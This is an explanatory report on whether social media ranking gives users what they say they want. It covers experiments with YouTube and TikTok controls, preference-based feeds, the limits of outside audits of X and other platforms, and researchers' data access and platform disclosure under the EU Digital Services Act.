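The first large test was Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), which used data from 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Clicking it triggered one of YouTube's own controls in the background, which the study had randomly assigned to each volunteer. The researchers then counted how often YouTube later recommended similar videos.

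| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One volunteer rejected a YouTube video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending similar videos about people whose organs were affected by something harmful they ate or drank.

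Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found a much more favourable result than Mozilla, using data from August 2022. Their automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, such as right-wing politics or antitheism, and then repeatedly tried to remove that subject from their recommendations. The most effective control was "Not interested", which was the weakest in Mozilla's test. It removed 88% of the subject's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the controls had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

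The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly on one subject and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it on whatever annoyed them and kept using YouTube, so they may have gone on watching videos much like the ones they had rejected. The measures also differed, with Mozilla counting videos similar to a rejected one and Liu and colleagues counting videos from a list of channels. The button can evidently work for someone persistent and consistent, but ordinary users shouldn't expect an 88% reduction.

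Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Most of those who did know had used it against unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

#### TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's phone app. The test accounts first searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, then watched every video on that subject in the For You feed. Within 200 videos, cooking made up 44.5% of the feed in the cooking runs, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

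The researchers then copied each account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that they could treat accounts with the same past differently. In a first test on cooking, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5% cooking videos. Accounts that skipped them got 16%, and accounts that pressed "Not Interested" got 4.75%, which was statistically indistinguishable from an account with no history of watching cooking. The accounts that pressed the button had watched each cooking video first, so the button outweighed the effect of watching, which usually brings more similar videos.

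Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each subject. After rejecting the subject for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again. The researchers called it a relapse if such an account then got significantly more of the subject than a matching account that kept rejecting it.

| Subject | Runs where the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
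|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. Someone who was tired of cooking videos in March but enjoys them in June will be glad that TikTok detected the change. But a user who rejected betting videos because of gambling losses, then watches a few on a bad evening, would want the earlier instruction to hold. TikTok records the same behaviour in both cases, but it could tell them apart by letting users say how long a rejection should last.

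The test accounts also behaved far more consistently than people do. They rejected one subject hundreds of videos in a row and never showed interest in anything else. Kaplan and colleagues accept that a statistically clear change could still disappoint a real user, who may expect one press to be enough. The button is hard to find because TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video.

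### Does the gap shrink when people describe the feed they want?

Buttons only let people react to posts they have already seen. Several recent experiments instead asked people what they wanted and built a feed from the answers.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* reports the clearest improvement. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in feeds built from an interview about their wishes, compared with 50% in their baseline feeds. Disapproval fell from 28% to 22%. Participants who filled in a structured form instead rated their feeds no better than the baseline, so the improvement depended on how people were asked. The gain is worthwhile, but participants had specified the baseline themselves, so the experiment compares two ways of asking people what they want. It doesn't show how much either would improve on a platform's engagement-based ranking.

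In Kim and colleagues' interviews, most participants were more satisfied with the feed they had built than with one ranked by total engagement. That comparison favours the participants' feeds, because people tend to like what they have made. Two participants deliberately ranked for engagement. One reasoned that a company would want users to stay on the site as long as possible.

#### Ranking by chosen values

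The tool in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* re-ranks people's own X feeds by how strongly, from 0 to 6, each post expresses each of 19 values. The user, or a questionnaire, gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the tool calculates:

score = sum over all values of (weight × strength of the value in the post)

If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. Engagement-based ranking uses the same kind of weighted sum, with predicted clicks in place of values.

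The researchers tested whether people could tell the resulting feed from X's own. In the first experiment, 141 people tried to pick out the feed ranked by a value they cared about. They succeeded 76% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. People recognised the feed 90% of the time when it was ranked by caring, but did no better than chance when it was ranked by interpersonal conformity, which concerns not upsetting others.

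In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 73% of the time when they had moved one slider and 61.5% of the time when they had moved more than one. People who want several things at once may therefore struggle to check whether a platform has followed their instructions.

Neither experiment asked people which feed they preferred. Someone can correctly identify the feed with more posts about caring and still find it dull, especially because the tool ignored everything else about a post, including whether its subject interested the reader.

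Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the correlation between the tool's rankings and X's own order averaged near zero, with individual values of Kendall's tau ranging from −0.57 to 0.67. A random shuffle of the posts would also average about zero, so this average can't show that the changes were improvements.

### What does a different ranking cost in engagement?

Platforms have a commercial reason to resist any ranking that reduces use, so the size of the reduction matters. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest independent test, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 people in the analysis, all in the United States, were each randomly assigned either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives, and a browser extension altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds.

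The experiment was mainly about affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. The last column gives the change in SD for the two rankings where it was statistically significant.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion | Not significant |
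| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted reports from 95 news outlets on subjects that suited the user | −0.044 |

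Across all five rankings, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X is surprising if X's ranking already maximizes the time people spend there. Changing what a ranking optimizes for evidently doesn't always reduce use. The effect depends on the change, since Diverse Approval was the only one of the five that reduced time on X.

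People's reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The survey asked whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection with others on each service, learned something useful, had a negative experience, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these two rankings may have pushed out posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. Ranking constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower had no clear effect on people's experiences.

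Add News reduced polarisation but made users' experience worse, so a company that judged it only by user satisfaction would reject it. A worse experience is to be expected when researchers choose a ranking for the good of society without asking users what they want. For the same reason, the trial can't show how use would change if stated preferences drove the ranking.

Time on X went up while reported experience across the three services went down, which is a reason not to treat time as a measure of satisfaction. But the experience figure combines the services, so people on X may have been happier while people on the other two were unhappy enough to pull down the average.

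#### Why the effects could be larger or smaller on a real platform

The extension worked only on desktop computers. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on desktop, but participants could still open the ordinary feed on their phones, which would weaken any effect, good or bad. Writers also had no reason to change their posts, because almost all of their readers still had the old ranking. If a platform switched everyone to the new ranking, writers might start producing more of what it rewarded.

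More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 completed the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so the comparison between rankings should still be fair. However, people who stay in a study for months may be unusually patient.

#### Short trials and long ones

A trial that lasts a few days can mislead because a new ranking may get a brief lift from novelty, or a brief drop because people can't find what they are used to. A similar experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), changed people's feelings about the other party within ten days, but that is too short to learn whether people will still be using the feed months later.

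Stray and colleagues expect users to settle into a new ranking within about three months, so they suspect that their six-month trial captured the lasting effect. If they are right, a platform could run rankings like these long term and lose only seconds of each desktop user's time per day. Those seconds add up over millions of users, though, and the trial didn't measure advertising revenue.

The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that a feed that tempts people less to keep scrolling would shorten each visit, because people would stop when they had had enough. It should also make visits more worthwhile, so over time people may open the app more often or be less likely to quit. Total minutes per day combine these effects, so a company that watched only that number could abandon a good change before it had time to improve return visits or retention.

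Companies' own experiments have had mixed results. When Facebook used survey answers to adjust its Reels ranking, high ratings and engagement both rose by about 5%. When platforms keep people on roughly chronological feeds, those people use the platforms less, even after months or years. But a chronological feed ignores everything the platform knows about what a person wants, including anything they have said. A better test of stated preferences would let people describe the feed they want, rank by those descriptions for at least six months, and record how satisfied people are, how long they stay on each visit and how often they return.

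## What can outside auditors not see?

Fully measuring the preference gap requires six kinds of data, and the platform holds all of them. Outside auditors work with substitutes, and each substitute introduces its own error.

| What a full measurement needs | What outsiders use instead | The error this brings |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate posts that the feed didn't show | The chronological baseline | Misses good posts from elsewhere, so the possible improvement looks too small |
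| The predicted scores for each post | The post's position, or a model trained on donated likes | Position also reflects filters and spacing rules, and a home-made model learns from far fewer people |
| The weights | Published code and company statements | The values may be old, or may never have been in use |
| Exposure logs, which record what each person saw and when | Browser extensions, donated histories and test accounts | Extensions usually miss phones, donated histories leave out the alternatives, and test accounts aren't people |
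| The platform's own survey answers | A survey of volunteers | The wording differs, and volunteers may not be typical users |
| The results of internal experiments | Paying people to switch feeds, or re-ranking posts in their browsers | Trials are smaller, and people can still open the ordinary feed elsewhere |

It is easy to underestimate how many candidate posts outside auditors miss. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes a system that gathers about 1,700 posts when someone opens the For You feed. An auditor who collects the top ten sees fewer than 1% of them.

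Survey answers and experiment results would help most, because a platform with both could calculate the gap directly. Suppose a platform serves a billion views a day and collects survey answers at the rate Kuaishou reported, at most one per 10,000 views. That is up to 100,000 answers a day. If the platform keeps 1% of its users on a chronological feed, about 1,000 of those answers come from them. In three weeks it would have more ratings of the chronological feed than the Twitter audit collected, without recruiting anyone. It could repeat the comparison whenever it changed the ranking.

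### How access narrowed

In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues captured the ranked feed with a browser extension but got the chronological feed from Twitter's data interface, a service through which other programs can request data. They finished on 27 February 2023, and Twitter withdrew free access for academic researchers the same year, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). Anyone repeating the audit now can capture both feeds with an extension, as Epstein and colleagues did in 2024, but has no free official source to check them against.

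In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers and journalists had used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. CrowdTangle never showed what was in an individual's feed, so its closure made little difference to measuring the preference gap. The closure did make it harder to see which posts were getting the most engagement.

Many platforms' terms also forbid scraping, which means collecting pages automatically with software. Some companies have acted on such terms:

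- In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw.
- The same year, the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch ended a project in which volunteers donated their Instagram feeds through a browser add-on. It said Facebook had threatened it, which the company denied.
- In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about the platform, partly over scraping. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024.

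The first two projects used much the same tool as a paired-feed audit. Auditors have kept using extensions since then, so the threat hasn't stopped this kind of research. But a small team has to consider whether it could afford even a lawsuit it would win. A British taskforce that spent a year gathering evidence on access concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

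### What X's published code reveals

X has published more of its ranking code than any other large platform. It first released the code in March 2023, updated it in July 2023 and September 2025, and published a rewritten version in January 2026.

Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the code that assembles the feed and traced each decision back to what produced it. In 13 places, they reached something the running code needs but the release doesn't contain, such as a model, a list or a setting.

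One example is how X scores a reply by a paying user for someone who doesn't follow that user. The published code discards posts older than 48 hours, a rule anyone can read. A model called Navi then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, but it runs on a separate service that X hasn't released. The system multiplies these predictions by weights and adds up the results. All 30 weights in the published code default to zero, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must set the real weights somewhere else. Finally, the system multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post comes from outside the viewer's network, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply. That leaves 56% of the original score, unless X has changed those numbers too.

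Readers of this version can therefore learn which behaviours X predicts but not which ones it rewards. X's language model, Grok, can label posts as "spam" or "low quality", and the code uses these labels without defining them, so they are just as hard to check. The code can also count how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user sees, although this setting is off by default. An outside auditor would need volunteers and months of work to build a similar record.

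#### Code can mislead without data

The 2023 code multiplied the scores of accounts with paid verification by 4 in their followers' feeds and by 2 in everyone else's, but *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, which used feeds collected a month before the first release, found that these accounts gained no more visibility than unverified ones. Someone who read only the code would expect them to gain a great deal.

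Both findings could be right. X may have added the boost after the researchers collected the feeds, or other parts of the ranking may have cancelled it out. In the 2025 version, the explicit boosts are gone or are in code that no longer runs. The ranking model still uses an author's verification status as an input, but the release doesn't show whether it helps or hurts.

Old code can also mislead auditors. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the 2025 release no longer defines, including the 17 engagement weights from 2023. All 36 are in code that the current feed doesn't use. An auditor who doesn't check which parts of the code still run could easily report on a mechanism that X had abandoned.

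#### What the 2026 releases add

X has since filled some of these gaps. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to release new ranking code within a week and then every four weeks, with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X published the rewritten system on 20 January. The May release described in xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026) includes a small trained version of the ranking model, so outsiders can run the whole process, from finding posts to ranking them. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, reports that X published its scoring weights in August but not the trained values of the model it actually uses.

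If the guide is right, X no longer keeps its weights secret, but an auditor who doesn't also know the model's predictions can't tell which post a user would see first. In the bicycle example, the friend's photograph scored 0.30 and ranked below the stranger's post, which scored 0.84. If the model had predicted an 8% chance of a reply to the photograph instead of 2%, the photograph would have scored 0.90 with the same weights and ranked first.

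The small model's predictions may differ from those of the full model. To reproduce a real person's feed, an auditor would also need that person's history and the posts available at the time. Even a perfect copy of the system would show only how X orders posts, so the auditor would still have to ask people whether they wanted to see those posts.

### Research by permission

When a company cooperates, researchers can run experiments that no outsider could. In the largest example, Meta worked with a group of academics to study Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For the study of ranking, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months and compared them with users who kept the ordinary ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

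People on the chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The change had no significant effect on how polarised they were. Because Meta changed the feeds itself, the experiment also covered phones, which browser extensions usually miss.

In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in the same journal that Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary ranking around the election to limit false claims about voting. The people who kept that ranking therefore saw less misinformation than they would have at other times.

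Suppose untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of a ranked feed and 3% of a chronological one. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 2% during the experiment, researchers will find that ranking reduces people's exposure to these sources, when it normally increases it.

In Meta's defence, the company had announced temporary election measures in November 2020. The experiment is still a fair comparison of the two feeds people had during those months, but the criticism limits how far the result applies to other times. To find out how far it applies, researchers would have to repeat the experiment in a quieter month, which only Meta could make possible.

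Michael Wagner, an academic the project engaged as an independent observer, praised the quality of the research but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and concluded that it shouldn't be a model for future work with companies.

### Access as a legal right

Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers can obtain public data (paragraph 12) and non-public data (paragraph 4) from very large online platforms without relying on the companies' goodwill.

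#### Public data under paragraph 12

Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, and they don't have to belong to a university or research institute. The large platforms mostly provide this data through research tools. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete these tools are. They used test accounts to record more than 4,000 posts from Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US election and TikTok's For You feed around the 2025 German election. They then looked for the same posts through the companies' research tools.

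The tools returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The posts they did return came with only some of the information a user's browser receives. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of data, while Meta's main research tool supplied 100. The missing items appeared to include warnings, fact-checking notes and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach.

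The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. For much of the study, researchers had full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and about half of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 100-follower threshold would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the study.

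Deleted posts are harder to deal with. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer available. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. If the posts that disappear are the ones people least wanted, an auditor who reconstructs a feed afterwards will think it was better than it was. Browser extensions avoid this by capturing posts as they appear, which is one reason auditors prefer them.

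Even with better tools for public data, researchers couldn't measure the gap between engagement and stated preferences. They could see a video and its view count, but not whose feeds it appeared in, what the system ranked below it, or whether anyone wanted it.

#### Non-public data under paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 covers much more. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of what researchers could request. The detailed rules, known as the delegated act, came into force on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). A request goes through these steps:

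1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator, requires this before any application.
2. The researcher applies through an EU portal to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms that is Coimisiún na Meán.
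3. The coordinator decides whether the applicant qualifies as a vetted researcher. The European Commission (2025) lists conditions that include belonging to a research institution, keeping the data secure, asking only for what the research needs and publishing the results free of charge.
4. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. Article 40 allows this on two grounds. The platform can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.
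6. The researcher gets access on agreed terms. Regulators can withdraw it at any time, as Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, points out.

The research must also help detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what platforms do about them. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children, and people's mental and physical health. A gap between what people engage with and what they say they want isn't on the list.

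To justify a data request, a researcher would have to connect the gap between engagement and stated preferences to a listed risk. Someone who suspects that a ranking system fills German feeds with angry political posts that users say they don't want could cite the risk to public debate. If teenagers seem to keep getting diet videos after rejecting them, the researcher could cite the risk to their health. A request about users who get more bicycle repair videos than they want would be harder to justify.

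#### Could researchers get surveys and experiments?

In principle, researchers could probably request both A/B test results and survey answers under the delegated act. Its introduction gives the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a feature on different users, as an example of data that researchers might request. It doesn't mention survey answers, but they are also non-public data and can be relevant to the same risks.

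A narrow request could cover most of what an auditor needs. For example, a researcher could ask for one month of survey answers from users in Germany, along with the wording of the question and, for each post, its position, its predicted engagement, and whether the platform had classed it as political. The request could leave out names and the text of the posts. If the platform kept some users on a chronological feed and surveyed them too, the researcher could compare the two groups' answers without seeing anyone's full history.

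The researcher would first need to know that the data exists. Platforms have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these are still underdeveloped and superficial, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). A platform could also object that exact predictions would reveal trade secrets. It might then offer broad bands such as "high" and "low", which would be enough to check whether people wanted the posts that scored well.

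### How requests and enforcement have gone

According to Weller's talk, no researcher had obtained approval under paragraph 4 by mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after applications opened. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their request for TikTok data on paid political content was rejected. Romania's 2024 presidential election had prompted the request, which they submitted on the day the portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán rejected it in February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed on five of seven points. For example, they hadn't justified the amount of data or the period it covered in enough detail. They also hadn't proved that they worked at universities,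 because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves rather than the platform. They say they applied before regulators had issued much guidance and treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They now advise involving a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start, which favours large institutions. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a related problem, in which researchers often need data access to win funding and need funding to get through the application for that access.

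Applications for public data have succeeded more often, but the results vary widely by company. X has rejected about three-quarters of them, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, according to another post by Bruns. Approved researchers may still get incomplete data. TikTok's tool was missing a quarter of the posts in the feed that Bekavac and Mayer recorded.

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has concentrated on public data so far. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome and left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Such findings aren't final, and a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for failing to give researchers proper access to data and for breaches involving its paid checkmark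 and its public record of advertisements. None of the three breaches concerned how X ranks posts.

The fine shows that ignoring researchers can cost a platform money. It is still unclear whether researchers can get the data they need to measure the gap, because the Commission hasn't yet had to enforce a paragraph 4 request that was refused.

### Reasons to keep some data closed

Privacy is the strongest reason to limit auditors' access. A record of everything someone watched might reveal an illness, a debt or an affair, even with the name removed. Researchers can also leak data. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app built by a university researcher.

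The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) warn that recommender systems can infer sensitive information by combining personal data. Audits can create similar risks, because a volunteer who shares a feed also shares posts from friends who haven't agreed to it. Milli and colleagues dealt with this by collecting only public tweets, so their audit missed posts from private accounts.

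Privacy can also conflict with accuracy. Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete data about posts that are no longer available. The rule protects someone who regrets a post, but it removes evidence of what the ranking showed users.

Security is a good reason to withhold some rules, because spammers who knew what triggers a filter could write posts to avoid it. Trade secrecy keeps competitors from copying the work that went into a ranking formula. Platforms weaken their case for secrecy when they call data too sensitive for researchers but sell it to customers, a practice Weller criticised.

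These reasons apply more strongly to some of the data in the table than to the rest. Individual exposure logs need strong privacy protection, while exact weights and scores raise concerns about manipulation and copying. Publishing the average survey ratings for a ranked feed and a chronological one would identify nobody and help spammers very little. A company may still prefer to keep that comparison private because the result could be embarrassing.

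### How restricted access weakens conclusions

Outside auditors have to recruit people willing to install software, and those people can differ greatly from other users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reused the feeds from the Twitter audit, in which 77% of participants leaned left and 23% leaned right. To compare the two sides fairly, the researchers matched each right-leaning participant with a similar left-leaning one, which left 376 of the original 806 people.

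Reusing data is sensible when it is so hard to collect, but two papers that share data can also share its flaws. Both of these papers describe Twitter during the same 17 days in February 2023. If something unusual happened to the ranking in that period, such as a boost for Musk's posts, it affected both sets of results.

Auditors also favor platforms that are easier to study. X opens in a desktop browser, lets users switch to a chronological feed and has published code, so auditors have studied it more than TikTok, which people mostly use on phones. The amount of criticism a platform receives is a poor guide to how badly it serves its users, because a platform that is harder to audit may have had fewer of its faults found.

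Outside auditors have the most difficulty establishing causes. In the reused Twitter data, the ranking increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones. That advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating each account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or shared them, and the account's verification type. The researchers say their work describes what users saw and does not strictly test what the algorithm caused.

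The pattern has at least three possible explanations. The ranking may reward agitating posts because people reply to them, Musk's attention may bring in engagement that the ranking then responds to, or engineers may have written a special rule. Lowering the weight on replies would help with the first but might not affect the third. X could test these explanations by checking the scores in its logs and changing one part of the ranking at a time for a random group of users, while outsiders can only compare the feeds users receive.

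## What must large platforms disclose in the European Union?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish the main signals behind their feeds, an assessment of the risks those feeds create, and the results of a yearly compliance check. It doesn't require them to report the preference gap. The gap can still matter legally if a platform relies on user controls to prevent a harm that the DSA covers and those controls don't work. The European Commission accused TikTok of this in November 2026.

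| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires | Does it reach the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | A plain statement of how recommender systems choose what to show | No |
| 28 | Online platforms that minors can use, except small ones | A high level of privacy, safety and security for minors | Partly, through guidelines that aren't binding |
| 34 | Very large online platforms | A yearly assessment of systemic risks | Only if the gap is evidence of a listed risk |
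| 35 | Very large online platforms | Effective measures against those risks | Only if a measure depends on what users ask for |
| 37 | Very large online platforms | A yearly audit by an independent organisation | Only through the other articles |
| 38 | Very large online platforms | A version of each feed that isn't based on profiling | No |
| 42 | Very large online platforms | Published reports on the risks, the measures and the audit | Only if the platform has measured it |

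### Naming the signals

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to set out "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" in their terms and conditions. Platforms must include at least "the criteria which are most significant" in deciding what a user sees and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". They must also describe any options users have to change the parameters.

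The law requires platforms to explain why a signal matters but not to disclose its numerical weight. For example, a platform can say that replies matter because they start conversations, without saying whether a reply counts twice or twenty times as much as a like.

Article 27 calls for statements like Meta's public description of the Instagram feed, which lists the predicted actions without their weights. A reader learns which signals count, but not how often people want the posts at the top.

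The bicycle example from the beginning shows how much such a list can leave open. The user wanted a friend's photograph, not a stranger's claim about road tax. Suppose two platforms both tell their users, "We rank posts by how likely you are to like or reply to them." Both give a like a weight of 1.

| | Weight of a reply | Score of the photograph | Score of the claim | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
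| Platform 1 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.08 | The photograph |
| Platform 2 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.84 | The claim |

The statement is true of both platforms, although only one gives this user what they want. Published weights would let readers distinguish the platforms, but wouldn't measure the gap between engagement and stated preferences. A weight of 10 might serve people on Platform 2 well if they replied mostly to their friends. Someone would have to ask users about the posts to find out whether it does.

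The DSA's rules on explanations and complaints don't help a user who dislikes the ranking either. Under Article 17 of the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2022), a platform that demotes a post must give reasons only to the person who posted it, and only if it demoted the post for being illegal or against its terms. The complaints system in Article 20 covers the same kinds of decision. If the friend's photograph ranks low because few people are likely to reply to it, these articles give neither the friend nor the user who wanted to see it a right to an explanation.

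### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling". Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, including their interests. A feed of the newest posts from followed accounts or a list of the most popular videos in a country would normally meet the requirement.

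This option lets people leave engagement-based ranking, but because it cannot use profiling, it also excludes most ways of ranking by stated preference. A system that uses surveys to predict whether a particular user would want each post profiles that user just as much as one that predicts their clicks. It is less clear whether a feed that only filters posts by topics the user has ticked also counts as profiling.

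The alternative may not suit people better. Going by the February 2023 Twitter audit, someone who switched to a chronological feed would have seen slightly fewer welcome posts overall, though the political posts would have been more welcome. Article 38 doesn't require platforms to publish how many people choose the option, how long they keep it or how they rate it, so it produces no public evidence on whether the option suits them better.

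### Assessing the risks of a feed

Articles 34 and 35 go further and address a feed's effects on people. Article 34 requires very large online platforms to assess, at least once a year, "any systemic risks in the Union" that come from the design or use of their services, including how severe and probable each risk is. They must also examine how "the design of their recommender systems" affects those risks. Article 35 then requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include testing and changing their ranking.

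This would provide information about the gap only if a platform assessed its ranking in some detail. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's assessment in its 2025 risk report. TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for a run of similar videos that break none of its rules but may harm someone who sees a lot of them. The company acknowledges in the report that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see and that repeated viewing may affect their wellbeing.

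TikTok didn't give this risk a rating of its own. It placed it in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and copying dangerous challenges. The whole category got one set of ratings:

| Rating | Result |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Inherent risk, before any safeguards | Medium-High |
| Residual risk, after safeguards | Medium |

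A single rating for several risks can hide a change in one of them. If TikTok made dangerous challenges much rarer while its feed became more repetitive, the category's rating could stay at "Medium". Isola also found little information on how TikTok had studied what users see after a first video on a sensitive theme, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

#### Counting users of a tool doesn't show that it works

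TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models meant to avoid showing many similar videos in a row. Isola notes that TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates. To support its "Medium" rating, the company cites how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But those removals can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows.

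TikTok also judged its user controls by how many people used them, not by how their feeds changed. Suppose 100,000 people whose feeds are 30% dieting videos tell an app that they don't want them. The share might fall to 5% and stay there, or it might fall to 5% for a week and then climb back to 25%. The number of people who used the control is 100,000 in both cases, but they got what they asked for only in the first.

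A platform could measure this easily, since it knows who rejected a topic and what it showed them afterwards. TikTok may have had a comparison group. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes Bloomberg's report on an internal TikTok review. According to the review, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users would test the changes much better than counting removed videos, although withholding a safety feature from so many people is hard to defend.

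### What Article 37 audits add

Article 37 requires a very large online platform to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether it has met its obligations under the DSA. This is a different kind of audit from the audits of feeds in earlier sections. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to report how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't.

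These auditors have a right to see relevant data that outsiders can't get. They could use it to test whether a platform's Article 27 statement is accurate, for example by removing one signal at a time from the formula and checking how much the order of posts changes. On Platform 2, removing likes gives the photograph a score of 0.20 and the claim a score of 0.80, so the claim still ranks first. Removing replies gives them scores of 0.10 and 0.04, so the photograph moves to the top. Replies therefore matter more than likes for this pair of posts, and a statement that mentioned only likes would be misleading.

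An auditor could also ask for survey answers when checking whether a safeguard works. But a platform with an accurate statement and a careful risk assessment can get a positive audit opinion even if its users don't want much of what they see.

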